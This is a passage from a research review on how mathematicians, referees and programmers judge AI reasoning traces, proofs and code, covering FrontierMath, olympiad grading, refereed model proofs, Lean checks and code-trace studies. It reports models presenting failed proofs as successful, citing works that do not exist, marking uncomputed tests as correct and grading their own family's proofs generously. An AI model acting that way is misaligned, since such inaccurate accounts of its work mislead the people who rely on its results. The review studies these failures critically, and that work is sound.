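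Lay readers might react quite differently, because the problems may be too obscure for the trace to persuade them. In Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, the writer, who once competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, says he can't understand FrontierMath problems. Someone in his position has to judge the answer by other means, such as the model's reputation. A reader can notice some of the defects that the mathematicians described without knowing any mathematics. For example, a lay reader who sees the model announce its final answer over and over might well distrust it, even when the answer is right.

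Experts don't always reach the second stage either. In spring 2025, 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley, California, to write problems that o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, couldn't solve. Each problem it failed to solve earned $7,500 for the mathematician who wrote it. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, gave the model a number theory question and watched it work for ten minutes. The model wrote that it would try a simpler version first, then solved the full problem correctly. Ono said, "That's what a scientist does."

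Another participant, Yang Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, also compared the model to a graduate student, but he meant it as praise. He said it did what a very good one would do, and more. He still shared Ono's worry that people would trust its results too much, and joked that it had mastered "proof by intimidation" because it stated everything with such confidence.

The two groups may have disagreed because o4-mini was better than o3-mini. Another possible reason is that the fourteen mathematicians read raw traces, while Ono, who watched the reasoning appear as the model worked, probably saw only a summary. A summary that begins with a simpler version of the problem looks like a researcher's plan, and it may leave out the wrong formulas and the loops. Ono is also a paid consultant for Epoch, though that seems unlikely to have made him more impressed by an OpenAI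 model.

The model's breadth makes it harder for experts to reach the second stage. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* points out that no one can be familiar with the frontier of every field the benchmark covers. A trace may draw on several of these fields, and a geometer reading a step that uses a theorem from number theory is closer to a lay reader than to an expert.

### Weaknesses of the survey

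The mathematicians in the survey were probably reading traces for problems they had written. Ho and colleagues call one of them the problem's author, and Glazer had earlier mentioned, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, a plan to publish authors' survey comments on the model's reasoning. An author knows both the answer and the intended route to it, which makes a shortcut much easier to recognise. As with Akbar's review of DeepSeek-R1's exam mistakes, we can't tell whether the readers would have accepted the wrong answers if they had met them in their own work.

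The mathematicians also knew they were reading a model's work. To test whether the reasoning looked human, Epoch could have mixed the traces with mathematicians' rough notes and asked readers to tell them apart. With 14 people and 29 traces, most traces probably had only one reader, and Ho and colleagues report no measure of agreement. One strict or generous reader could have changed the percentages noticeably, especially those for the 13 correct and 16 incorrect answers.

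The traces may not be typical of the model. OpenAI ran the evaluation on a subset of the problems and with its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Epoch received only some of the traces, and Ho and colleagues don't say who chose them. The model was right in 45% of the traces that the mathematicians read, but in only 11% of cases in Epoch's own test, according to Glazer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives a stronger scaffold, more computing power and a different set of problems as possible reasons why OpenAI's results were higher. Ordinary users of o3-mini may therefore have met more bad reasoning than the survey suggests.

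OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has exclusive access to all 290 problems in the main set, Tiers 1 to 3, and to the solutions of 237 of them. Epoch compared how GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, did on problems that OpenAI could and could not see in full. In the main set, it scored 52% on the problems OpenAI could see in full and 42% on the others. In the harder Tier 4, it scored 25% and 55%. Neither difference was significant, which is some reassurance that access didn't inflate the scores. The funding also doesn't seem to have softened the survey's findings, which were critical, but OpenAI supplied the evidence, and that is a more serious concern.

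Even the number of correct answers is uncertain. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. At that rate, about 12 of the 29 problems in the survey would have contained an error. Some corrections may not have changed the answer, but some of the model's answers may have been graded against a wrong one.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prioritize checking whether the traces were faithful, which matters particularly for cheesing. A model that wrote no proof in its trace might still have learned the pattern from a published theorem and not mentioned it. The mathematicians could therefore be more confident that the written argument had a gap than that the model had guessed.

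One failed attempt doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 85 problems in a single run, but 134 at least once over 32 runs. A mathematician who read one failed trace for each problem would have concluded that GPT-5 couldn't solve many problems that it sometimes could.

### FrontierMath at the end of 2026

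Models now solve nearly all of the problems. GPT-5 got 29% of Tiers 1 to 3 right in a single run in 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro later got 50%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% by June 2026. Tier 4 scores rose more steeply. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31% in January 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the company's newest model in September. The scores from June onwards are for the corrected version, so part of the rise may come from better answer keys.

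These scores don't measure how many right answers rest on unproved guesses. The argument that guessing must be rare because models get so little right no longer applies, though it made sense when they solved 2% of the problems. There are signs that newer models may prove more of what they use. In 2025 Epoch AI asked two professional mathematicians to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Epoch's *AI in math* reports better precision and use of knowledge, but limited creativity and problems with citations. Several mathematicians reviewed GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions mostly favourably, though some found its explanations imprecise. In both cases the mathematicians probably judged finished answers, with at most a summary of the reasoning.

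The complaint about creativity has changed more than the complaint about precision. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a newer set of unsolved research problems, acknowledges that AI systems had made significant contributions to mathematics by July 2026, but says that even the most impressive had so far applied known techniques. The mathematician who compared o3-mini-high to a graduate student said that it couldn't apply what it had read in a novel way, and later models have plainly improved on that.

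A benchmark can rule out lucky guesses by requiring a proof that a computer can check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Ordinary FrontierMath problems all have known solutions, unlike these, so the gap between 98% and 3% mostly reflects the difficulty of the Erdős problems and can't be used to estimate how often models guess.

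## Mathematicians grade and referee proofs written by models

FrontierMath problems require only an answer, so the traces that Epoch's fourteen mathematicians read were rough working. A wrong turn in a trace does no harm if the model later abandons it. A proof, however, is finished reasoning offered for checking. The author asserts every line, so a wrong one is a fault even if the theorem is true.

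In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems. A referee needs only a manuscript, but according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, each solution came with a manuscript, a formal proof that a computer can check, and the model's narration of its thinking.

### Olympiad proofs in 2025

The best-known grading of model proofs is now out of date. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition that requires full proofs (*Proof or Bluff*, 2025). They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models could not have seen the problems in training. They later extended the test to 11 models.

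The four judges had all belonged to a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Their expertise in contest problems suited this task but differed from a research mathematician's. Two judges independently marked each proof out of seven, without seeing the model's trace. One problem asked for a proof that, when n is a large enough odd number, every digit of n^k in base 2n exceeds a given number d. The marking scheme gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound, and one for finishing the argument. Judges could also give credit for approaches not in the scheme.

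Each model tried each of the six problems four times, and six perfect proofs would have earned 42 points. The original DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.0 and o3-mini 0.9. The best score was 12.6, or 30%, from a version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May. The four best models were all added to the test after the first grading, when the models' identities could no longer be fully hidden from the judges. Of those four, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public.

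Judges recorded the first error in each failed proof. Flawed logic was the most common, as when Claude 3.7 showed that something held in one case and then stated that it held in all cases. Models also extended patterns from small examples without proof, as o3-mini-high had on FrontierMath, but here doing so earned few marks. On the sixth problem, all four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts cited works that the judges could not find. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models almost always presented their attempts as successful. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution.

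Good presentation did not indicate a good proof. Petrov and colleagues praise the solutions from o3-mini and o1-pro as clear, logical and easy to read, yet those two models were among the three lowest scorers. o3-mini often labeled a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it.

The team also had three models grade the proofs, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded proof.

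| Proofs written by | Human judges | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 models | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

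o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave about four times as many points as the human judges and barely distinguished the best proofs from the worst. o4-mini did better, but it seems to have favoured its own family, overmarking OpenAI's four models by 8.5 points on average and the other seven by 2.8. People with contest training could find mistakes easily enough when they had a correct solution, but these models still graded inaccurately with one.

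Scores rose quickly after that. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a new model had earned 35 of 42 points at that year's IMO, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that every model with a gold-medal score solved the first five problems and got nothing for the sixth. The first five were easy to medium by IMO standards and the sixth was extremely hard, so these scores give little information about how the models would do on problems of intermediate difficulty.

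### Two mathematicians try Deep Think

Deep Think was the public variant of Google's gold-medal model. Google commissioned Epoch's evaluation, though Epoch kept editorial control. To test the model on harder proofs, Epoch gave it two problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each, and it solved neither.

One problem concerns a snail that must cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column holds more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the start, remembering what it has seen. Surprisingly, three attempts are enough to guarantee a crossing, and no smaller number is. Deep Think gave the answer three four times out of ten, but its argument was completely wrong. It sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and claimed that some third attempt must succeed, without describing that attempt. The argument fails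 when the monsters in those columns are on diagonally adjacent squares, because the snail cannot pass between them. A program that checked only the number would have given Deep Think four points out of ten for proofs that a reader would have given no points.

The two mathematicians who tried Deep Think for Epoch asked it their own questions and saw its answers but not its hidden reasoning. Paata Ivanisvili posed eight problems from his research, and for six of them Deep Think cited work that did not exist or did not contain the result the model claimed. He concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand, but he praised the model for finding the true bottleneck in an argument "without drifting into confident nonsense".

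Dan Romik got better references, which were accurate and included a recent paper he had not known about. Deep Think also proved a lemma in number theory that he only roughly understood, and it found a real logical error in his graduate textbook, though it also reported many errors that were not there. But it failed on a challenge problem that the older o3-mini had solved to his amazement. These impressions come from two readers who asked a few questions each, so they depend heavily on what each man happened to ask. Both could catch mistakes because they asked about familiar mathematics.

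### First Proof in February 2026

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians tested models on research mathematics. They published ten questions that had come up in their own work and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could send in a proof, and there was no formal grading.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted the results on 14 February, a day after the mathematicians posted their own solutions. Scientific American reported the company's claim that six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct, and added that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five such proofs. OpenAI had believed its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and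 further analysis by other mathematicians.

The recorded belief in the false proof was OpenAI's own, not that of outside experts. OpenAI consulted such experts and asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after their feedback, but it does not say that any of them had accepted the second proof, or what was wrong with it. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the team was particularly pleased by the solutions to problems 4 and 6 because many of them were familiar with those fields. That suggests they knew some of the other fields less well, and would have found it harder to judge a convincing proof there.

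*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool that referees papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision. In another case, a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to repair a faulty proof. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, found no errors, but OSVerify then found one that broke the proof.

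In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, "without any hesitation". One of the eleven preprints with mistakes also concerned unit distances, though it may have been a different paper.

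### Thirty referees read 39 proofs

A second round in June 2026 had proper controls. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten solved but unpublished problems and gave them to four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that university teams had built on public models. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to referee the proofs, three for each problem, all experts in its field. They knew that models had written the proofs but not which system had written each one, because the editors had replaced the systems' names with animal names. Two or three referees read each proof, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict.

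| Verdict | What it meant | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | The approach may work but needs significant repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

A referee who found a gap had to decide whether she would trust a competent colleague to fix it without seeing the correction herself. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions. By that standard, 17 of the 39 proofs passed, covering seven of the ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced passing proofs for five problems.

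The referees repeatedly found that proofs treated routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest one. Someone who checks only a few lines can easily miss this, because most lines will be fine. An expert has the advantage of knowing which step should be difficult. All the referees rejected one ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proof about matroids, which are structures that generalise the idea of independence. The proof was generally clear, but it gave only a vague paragraph about standard arguments in place of its most crucial step.

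Another rejected proof, also from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, addressed whether a random process can settle into more than one long-run equilibrium. The model cited a published theorem as though it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one. The exceptions were the central difficulty, although the error looks harmless because they have probability zero. The editors say a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

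Other failures were easier to detect. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT by quoting a theorem that was essentially the problem itself. It attributed the theorem to one of Guth's own papers, which contains no such statement. Anyone with access to the paper could have found the error by checking it, whatever their training.

A proof's readability did not reliably show whether it was correct. All three referees found one proof in lattice theory correct and complete, but one of them warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". A topology proof was also mathematically sound, but the referees agreed that it was too badly written to meet publication standards. A lay reader judging by style would have ranked both below the matroid proof.

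Referees mostly agreed on rejections and argued about borderline cases. One proof depended on a supposedly known fact that was not in the literature, and its referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. They thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for ways to prove it.

They still had an easier task than a mathematician who meets a model's proof in her own work. Their reports compare the proofs with the human solutions, so the mathematicians had a correct argument to consult, as Akbar did with DeepSeek-R1's exam mistakes. The results are good evidence of how often the four systems produced sound proofs, but not of how often an unsuspecting expert would accept a false one.

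*The AI Research Assistant* (2026) gives only one researcher's account, in which a model supplied a mathematical statement with a believable proof. The researcher thought the statement was too good to be true, because he knew what it implied and saw that it could hold only under an extra condition. He then went through the proof carefully and found a false claim in it.

### What a check in Lean settles

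Formal verification removes the need to trust a human or a model to check the steps. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones and from a few basic axioms. A skipped step or a wrong sign makes the check fail, even if the surrounding prose is fluent.

The reader still has to check what a Lean file proves. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post about OpenAI's August release, a Lean proof can rest on an added axiom, which the author assumes without proof, or contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to skip a missing argument. It can also prove the wrong statement. Suppose a model sets out to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but its Lean statement omits the requirement that the two numbers be prime. Every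 number n is the sum of 0 and n, so the proof takes one line and Lean accepts it.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) evaluates four Lean files that contestants submitted for one conjecture. One was a correct and complete proof, one proved only partial results, and the other two had major problems and did not formalize the theorem's statement at all. Judging whether a formal statement matches a conjecture requires understanding both Lean and the mathematics, but it is usually much less work than refereeing the proof.

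### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and, in October 2026, published 722 manuscripts on the results it thought significant enough. Many, but not all, had Lean proofs. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number of formalized results at 300. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative says about half the results were published without full verification. The two figures roughly agree if the 300 are individual manuscripts.

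Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three belonged to a group without Lean proofs. This is consistent with formal checking working, although a single shared error is weak evidence. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in part to correct statements and clarify hypotheses. Lean can't prevent such errors if the manuscript claims something different from the formal version. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to come to light.

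Reactions from other mathematicians ranged from awe to anger. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that anyone who proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. But Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

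Many complaints were that the papers were hard to understand, a problem Lean does not fix. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". According to Tom's Hardware, researchers told The Verge about nonsensical explanations and formulas, and results that others had already published.

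Experts can disagree about whether a proof is ready even when none of them has found a mistake. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares two assessments of a chapter from the August release, on a conjecture about the volume of convex shapes. Neither assessor confirmed an error. One recommended minor revisions, while the other asked for major revisions because several arguments were too compressed to check independently. The audit calls the chapter's status "verification incomplete". According to noze, all ten August results came with Lean proofs. If this chapter's Lean proof states the right theorem, the result is true, and the assessors disagree about whether a person can confirm it by reading.

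## Researchers and programmers examine reasoning traces about code

Lean can confirm every step of a proof, but programmers usually rely on tests, which are weaker checks that take much less work. A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the correct one. Researchers who study reasoning traces about code use tests to find out which of a model's programs work, and people with programming experience read the reasoning and sort it into types. None of these readers had to decide whether to accept a model's code, so the studies describe what traces contain and how far readers agree about them, but don't measure reliance on the model.

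### A wrong diagnosis that seems to fix the bug

Suppose a shop's website shows search results ten to a page. A customer reports that a search for kettles found 25 results but showed only 20. This Python function divides the results into pages:

```
1  def pages(results, size):
2      count = len(results) // size
3      out = []
4      for n in range(count):
5          start = n * size
6          out.append(results[start:start + size])
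7      return out
```

The symbol `//` divides and rounds down, and `range(count)` produces the numbers from 0 to count − 1. A reasoning model might write this invented trace:

> The last page is missing, which looks like an off-by-one error. The loop on line 4 stops at count − 1, so it never reaches the final page. Changing it to range(count + 1) would include that page. With 25 results, count is 2, so the loop would run for 0, 1 and 2, and the third page would correctly hold the last five.

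Most of this is true. The loop does stop at count − 1, programmers often make off-by-one errors, and the repaired site would show all 25 kettles. But the mistake is on line 2, not line 4. Line 2 rounds 25 ÷ 10 down to 2, although the shop needs three pages. A test with 20 results exposes the error in the model's fix, because they should fill two pages and the model's version produces a third, empty one. Rounding up on line 2 passes both tests.

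The second test takes a minute to write, and its result doesn't depend on how convincing its author found the trace. The shop's manager, who knows that 20 kettles fill two pages, could think of it without knowing how to program. A test can therefore protect readers who know what the program should do but could not have found the flaw in the argument.

A programmer can try a repair on a copy of the program and throw it away if it is bad, but a doctor rarely has an equivalent. When DeepSeek-R1 chose surgery before heparin for the man with the cold leg, nobody could have treated him both ways and compared the results. A biopsy or a later scan may settle a diagnosis, but it takes time and may carry risks, and some patients recover despite the wrong treatment.

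### What two programmers found in 1,150 traces

Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, gave five open models 230 Python tasks drawn from real software projects. Four were Alibaba's QwQ-32B and three sizes of its newer Qwen3. The fifth was DeepSeek-R1-7B, which DeepSeek built on an Alibaba mathematics model. It is much smaller than the R1 whose reasoning the doctors read.

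Two annotators with more than five years of programming experience read the raw traces. They described the passages of 725 traces in short phrases and grouped the phrases into types of step. They then labelled the other 425 traces independently, agreeing with a kappa of 0.71, and an arbitrator helped them settle disagreements. They identified 15 types of step in four phases.

| Phase | Types of step |
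|---|---|
| Gathering requirements | Restating the task, reading its context, noting constraints |
| Planning | Recalling knowledge, planning the program's flow, comparing solutions, noticing ambiguity |
| Writing code | Drafting fragments, writing the complete function |
| Reflection | Writing tests, exploring alternatives, listing unusual inputs, finding flaws, checking style, declaring the task done |

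The Alibaba models worked in loops, often going back to reconsider their plans. DeepSeek-R1-7B went more directly from the task to the answer. It compared solutions, noticed ambiguities, listed unusual inputs and explored alternatives in only 15% to 46% of its traces, while the others did so in more than 80%. It also solved the fewest tasks, 15.2% compared with 21.3% to 30.9% for the others.

There is little good evidence that a trace full of second thoughts deserves more trust. The smallest version of Qwen3 solved more tasks with reasoning turned off (24.8%) than with it on (21.3%). The two larger versions gained only one or two percentage points from reasoning, so their looping traces explain little of their lead over DeepSeek-R1-7B. Success was slightly lower when models noticed ambiguity or compared solutions, perhaps because they do these things when a task description leaves something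 out.

Writing tests had the strongest link with correct code, though the link was weak. Task difficulty probably explains some of it, since the models wrote tests for about 40% of the tasks that needed nothing outside the function itself, but for fewer than 11% of those that depended on other parts of a project, which they seldom solved. When Halim and colleagues told the models to write tests first, each model solved between one and five more of the 230 tasks. The team cautions that the models' randomness rules out a firm conclusion.

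The models also never ran these tests. In a trace, a model writes down an input, works out in prose what the code would return and declares the result correct. When Qwen3-14B did this for a function that converts file sizes to bytes, it multiplied wrongly for 1.5 gigabytes (the right figure is 1,610,612,736) and still marked the test as correct. Such a test gives a developer a useful input to try, but she has to run the test herself.

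The declaration at the end of a trace is no better evidence, because the models nearly always made one. Qwen3-1.7B once wrote that its code might have problems but was the best it could do under time constraints, although the prompt set no time limit.

### Traces about bugs

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compares traces about writing code with traces about fixing it. The traces came from four open reasoning models, and the bugs came from BugsInPy, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects. Two of the researchers sorted 3,943 segments from 104 traces into six types without knowing which answers were correct, a safeguard that most of the medical studies lacked. The team left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens to keep the work manageable, so the sample probably misses some of the messiest traces.

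The two annotators gave the same label to 68.6% of the segments, a kappa of 0.57. Three annotators had reached 0.79 on a trial set of 92 segments. Even people who had written the definitions often disagreed about a passage's function, which is easier to judge than its correctness.

When the models wrote new code, 34.3% of the segments in their reasoning traces checked a proposed answer. When they fixed bugs, only 4.8% did, while 46.1% explained the cause of the failure or located the faulty code. The models fixed between 6.0% and 7.9% of the bugs on average. A repair can fail even if the diagnosis is right, since the new code may not compile. But if a developer had accepted every repair because its diagnosis sounded right, more than 92% of the accepted repairs would have failed.

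Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*. They found that models repeatedly checked their work when debugging. The results differ partly because their verification category includes debugging, so a passage in which the model looks for a fault can count as a check. Their bugs were also much easier, and a May 2025 version of R1 fixed 88.8% of them. Models did most of the labelling for the 3,376 traces, and two people who relabelled a sample largely agreed with the models' labels (kappa 0.82).

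Three models judged whether each trace was valid, meaning consistent and progressing coherently towards a solution. One of these models had also labelled the steps, and two people decided the doubtful cases. For the May version of R1, the invalid traces averaged 6,609 tokens and the valid ones 3,690. Moëll and colleagues similarly found that R1's wrong medical answers came with longer traces. But Yin and colleagues counted unnecessary detours as a fault even when the final answer was correct, so their definition itself made longer traces more likely to be judged invalid.

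They also found that valid traces tended to return to a check after each change, while invalid ones went back and forth between proposing new designs and recalling facts. When a smaller version of R1 wrote code, this back-and-forth appeared in 56.4% of invalid traces and 15.9% of valid ones. A reader could easily look for it, but that would not have helped with the kettles, where the model made one change and checked it straight away.

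Much of a long trace may not matter to the answer. Huang and colleagues cut their stored traces in half and gave the first halves to a model that wrote the code without further reasoning. On the two sets of code-writing tasks, the model solved at most about three percentage points fewer tasks than with the full traces, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Graduate students mark the reasoning

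In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) asked 21 computer science graduate students to judge the quality of reasoning by six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on 100 Python tasks. The students knew Python, but the paper doesn't present them as working developers. They read step-by-step explanations instead of raw traces, which the researchers considered too long and difficult to evaluate. The researchers told every model to set out its reasoning in labelled steps, and the models wrote about six steps per task.

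The students judged whether each step was necessary and followed from the ones before it, and whether the steps covered every requirement. Their agreement was high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 for completeness and 0.93 for the other two criteria. These figures are for the average of three students' marks, and the completeness figure for one student would be about 0.863 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.863) = 0.68. The paper states that each student marked ten tasks and three students marked each task, which would have required 30 students.

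The most common flaw was incomplete reasoning, which affected 44.5% of the explanations, and 32.2% neglected unusual inputs. In one task, the program had to double the numbers in a string of data, including numbers inside longer pieces of text. The model's steps covered text that consisted only of a number, but not numbers inside longer text. A student could spot this by checking the steps against the requirements, and a test with the text "5 apples" would have caught the omission if it was also in the code.

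The students' completeness marks were only weakly related to whether the code worked. The correlation between completeness and failure was −0.22 on the 14 hard tasks and −0.10 on the other 86. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse one. An explanation can omit a case that the code handles correctly, or describe a sound plan that the code doesn't follow. *Are They All Good?* (2025) reports faulty code after correct reasoning and, less often, correct code after incorrect reasoning.

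The number of steps was no more reliable as a sign of success. On the hard tasks, R1 tended to succeed with fewer steps (a correlation of −0.58) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with more (0.79). Fourteen tasks are too few to establish a pattern for either model, but a rule of thumb about length that works for one model may mislead people reading another model's traces.

### When tests don't help

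A test is useful only if it works and covers the right case. Before Huang and colleagues tried their models on BugsInPy, they removed 17 of its 501 bugs as unsuitable and ran the tests for the other 484. The project's own accepted fix failed the tests for 68 bugs, the tests timed out for 83, the project didn't compile for one, and the faulty program already passed for four. The tests couldn't be used to tell a good repair from a bad one for these 156 bugs, about a third of those tested. The team's software environment may have caused some of these failures, but developers who return to old projects face similar trouble.

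The four faulty programs that passed are the most dangerous for a trusting reader, because a passing test seems to confirm a wrong diagnosis. The customer's own search also seems to confirm one in the kettle example. A model that writes both the repair and its test is likely to test the case it has just reasoned about.

Tests also can't check requirements that nobody has written a test for. *Interacting with AI Reasoning Models* (Treude and Kula, 2025) describes a request for code that produces a PDF report. Gemini recommended a simple software library, and its displayed reasoning shows that it had assumed a simple report. A test that only looks for a PDF would pass, but a developer who needed complex layouts could catch the problem earlier by reading the reasoning.

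Such an assumption is hard to find. Treude and Kula argue that software engineers rarely have time to read a model's reasoning in detail, because it is long and repetitive and mixes assumptions with conclusions. The reasoning of different models may also lead to conflicting advice. When Treude and Kula asked about security flaws in a short program, OpenAI's o1 listed several, while Gemini treated much the same faults as ordinary bugs. Their paper is a proposal based on these two examples, with no data from developers. But the point about time is plausible, since the median trace that one model wrote for a BugsInPy bug was about 3,500 tokens, roughly ten minutes of reading.

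A brief search of research preprints found no controlled study in which working developers read raw traces while reviewing or debugging code. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) came closest, but its 34 participants saw explanations written for them rather than raw traces.

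## Developers judge and rely on model-written code and explanations

Programmers who use commercial tools mostly see the code a model wrote, often with an explanation, and must decide what to do with it. Several studies put developers in this position, so they can measure trust and reliance, which the studies of reasoning traces about code did not measure.

### Explanations for security warnings

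Many companies check their code with a static analyser, a program that scans source code without running it and warns of possible security flaws. One common flaw is SQL injection, where text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command, letting a malicious visitor read or delete data. The analyser reports where the text enters the program and where it could do damage. Its warnings are terse and sometimes false, and developers tend to dismiss the ones they can't interpret.

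Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, tested SAFE, a tool that uses a language model to explain vulnerability warnings from a static analyser. The model only explains the warnings, so readers saw neither a reasoning trace nor a defence of the model's own answer.

The team compared two versions. In the older one, the model received the warning with a snippet of code, and the reader chose a beginner, intermediate or advanced explanation. In the newer one, the model first had to look up the analyser's rule and read the relevant parts of the program. Its explanation began with a one-sentence summary, offered more detail on request, and explained each step of the data's path through the program, with a link to the line of code.

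The 24 participants included ten software developers, four students and a security engineer. Fifteen had developed software professionally for at least three years, but 14 had never used a static analyser, and 12 had less than a year's experience with Java, the language of the test program. Each person spent 15 minutes with each version, using a different set of five warnings each time, and judged whether each warning was real and proposed a fix. Five of the ten warnings were false alarms.

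| Measure | Older version | Newer version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score (out of 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |
| Warnings judged correctly | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Proposed fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Minutes per warning | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.21 |

Participants also rated both versions on five-point scales. The largest difference was for giving clear next steps, where the newer version scored 0.67 points higher, but this narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of ratings (p = 0.057). The newer version's trust rating was only 0.04 points higher.

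Johnson and colleagues found that the odds of a better rating on a four-level scale were 2.6 times higher with the newer version, though they report this as the odds of a correct fix. The interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, so there may have been no improvement. But people proposed better fixes with the version that they said gave clearer next steps, which makes a real benefit more plausible. The accuracy result is weak evidence because participants completed only 124 of the 240 possible judgements, or two or three per person with each version.

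### Why the trust ratings stayed flat

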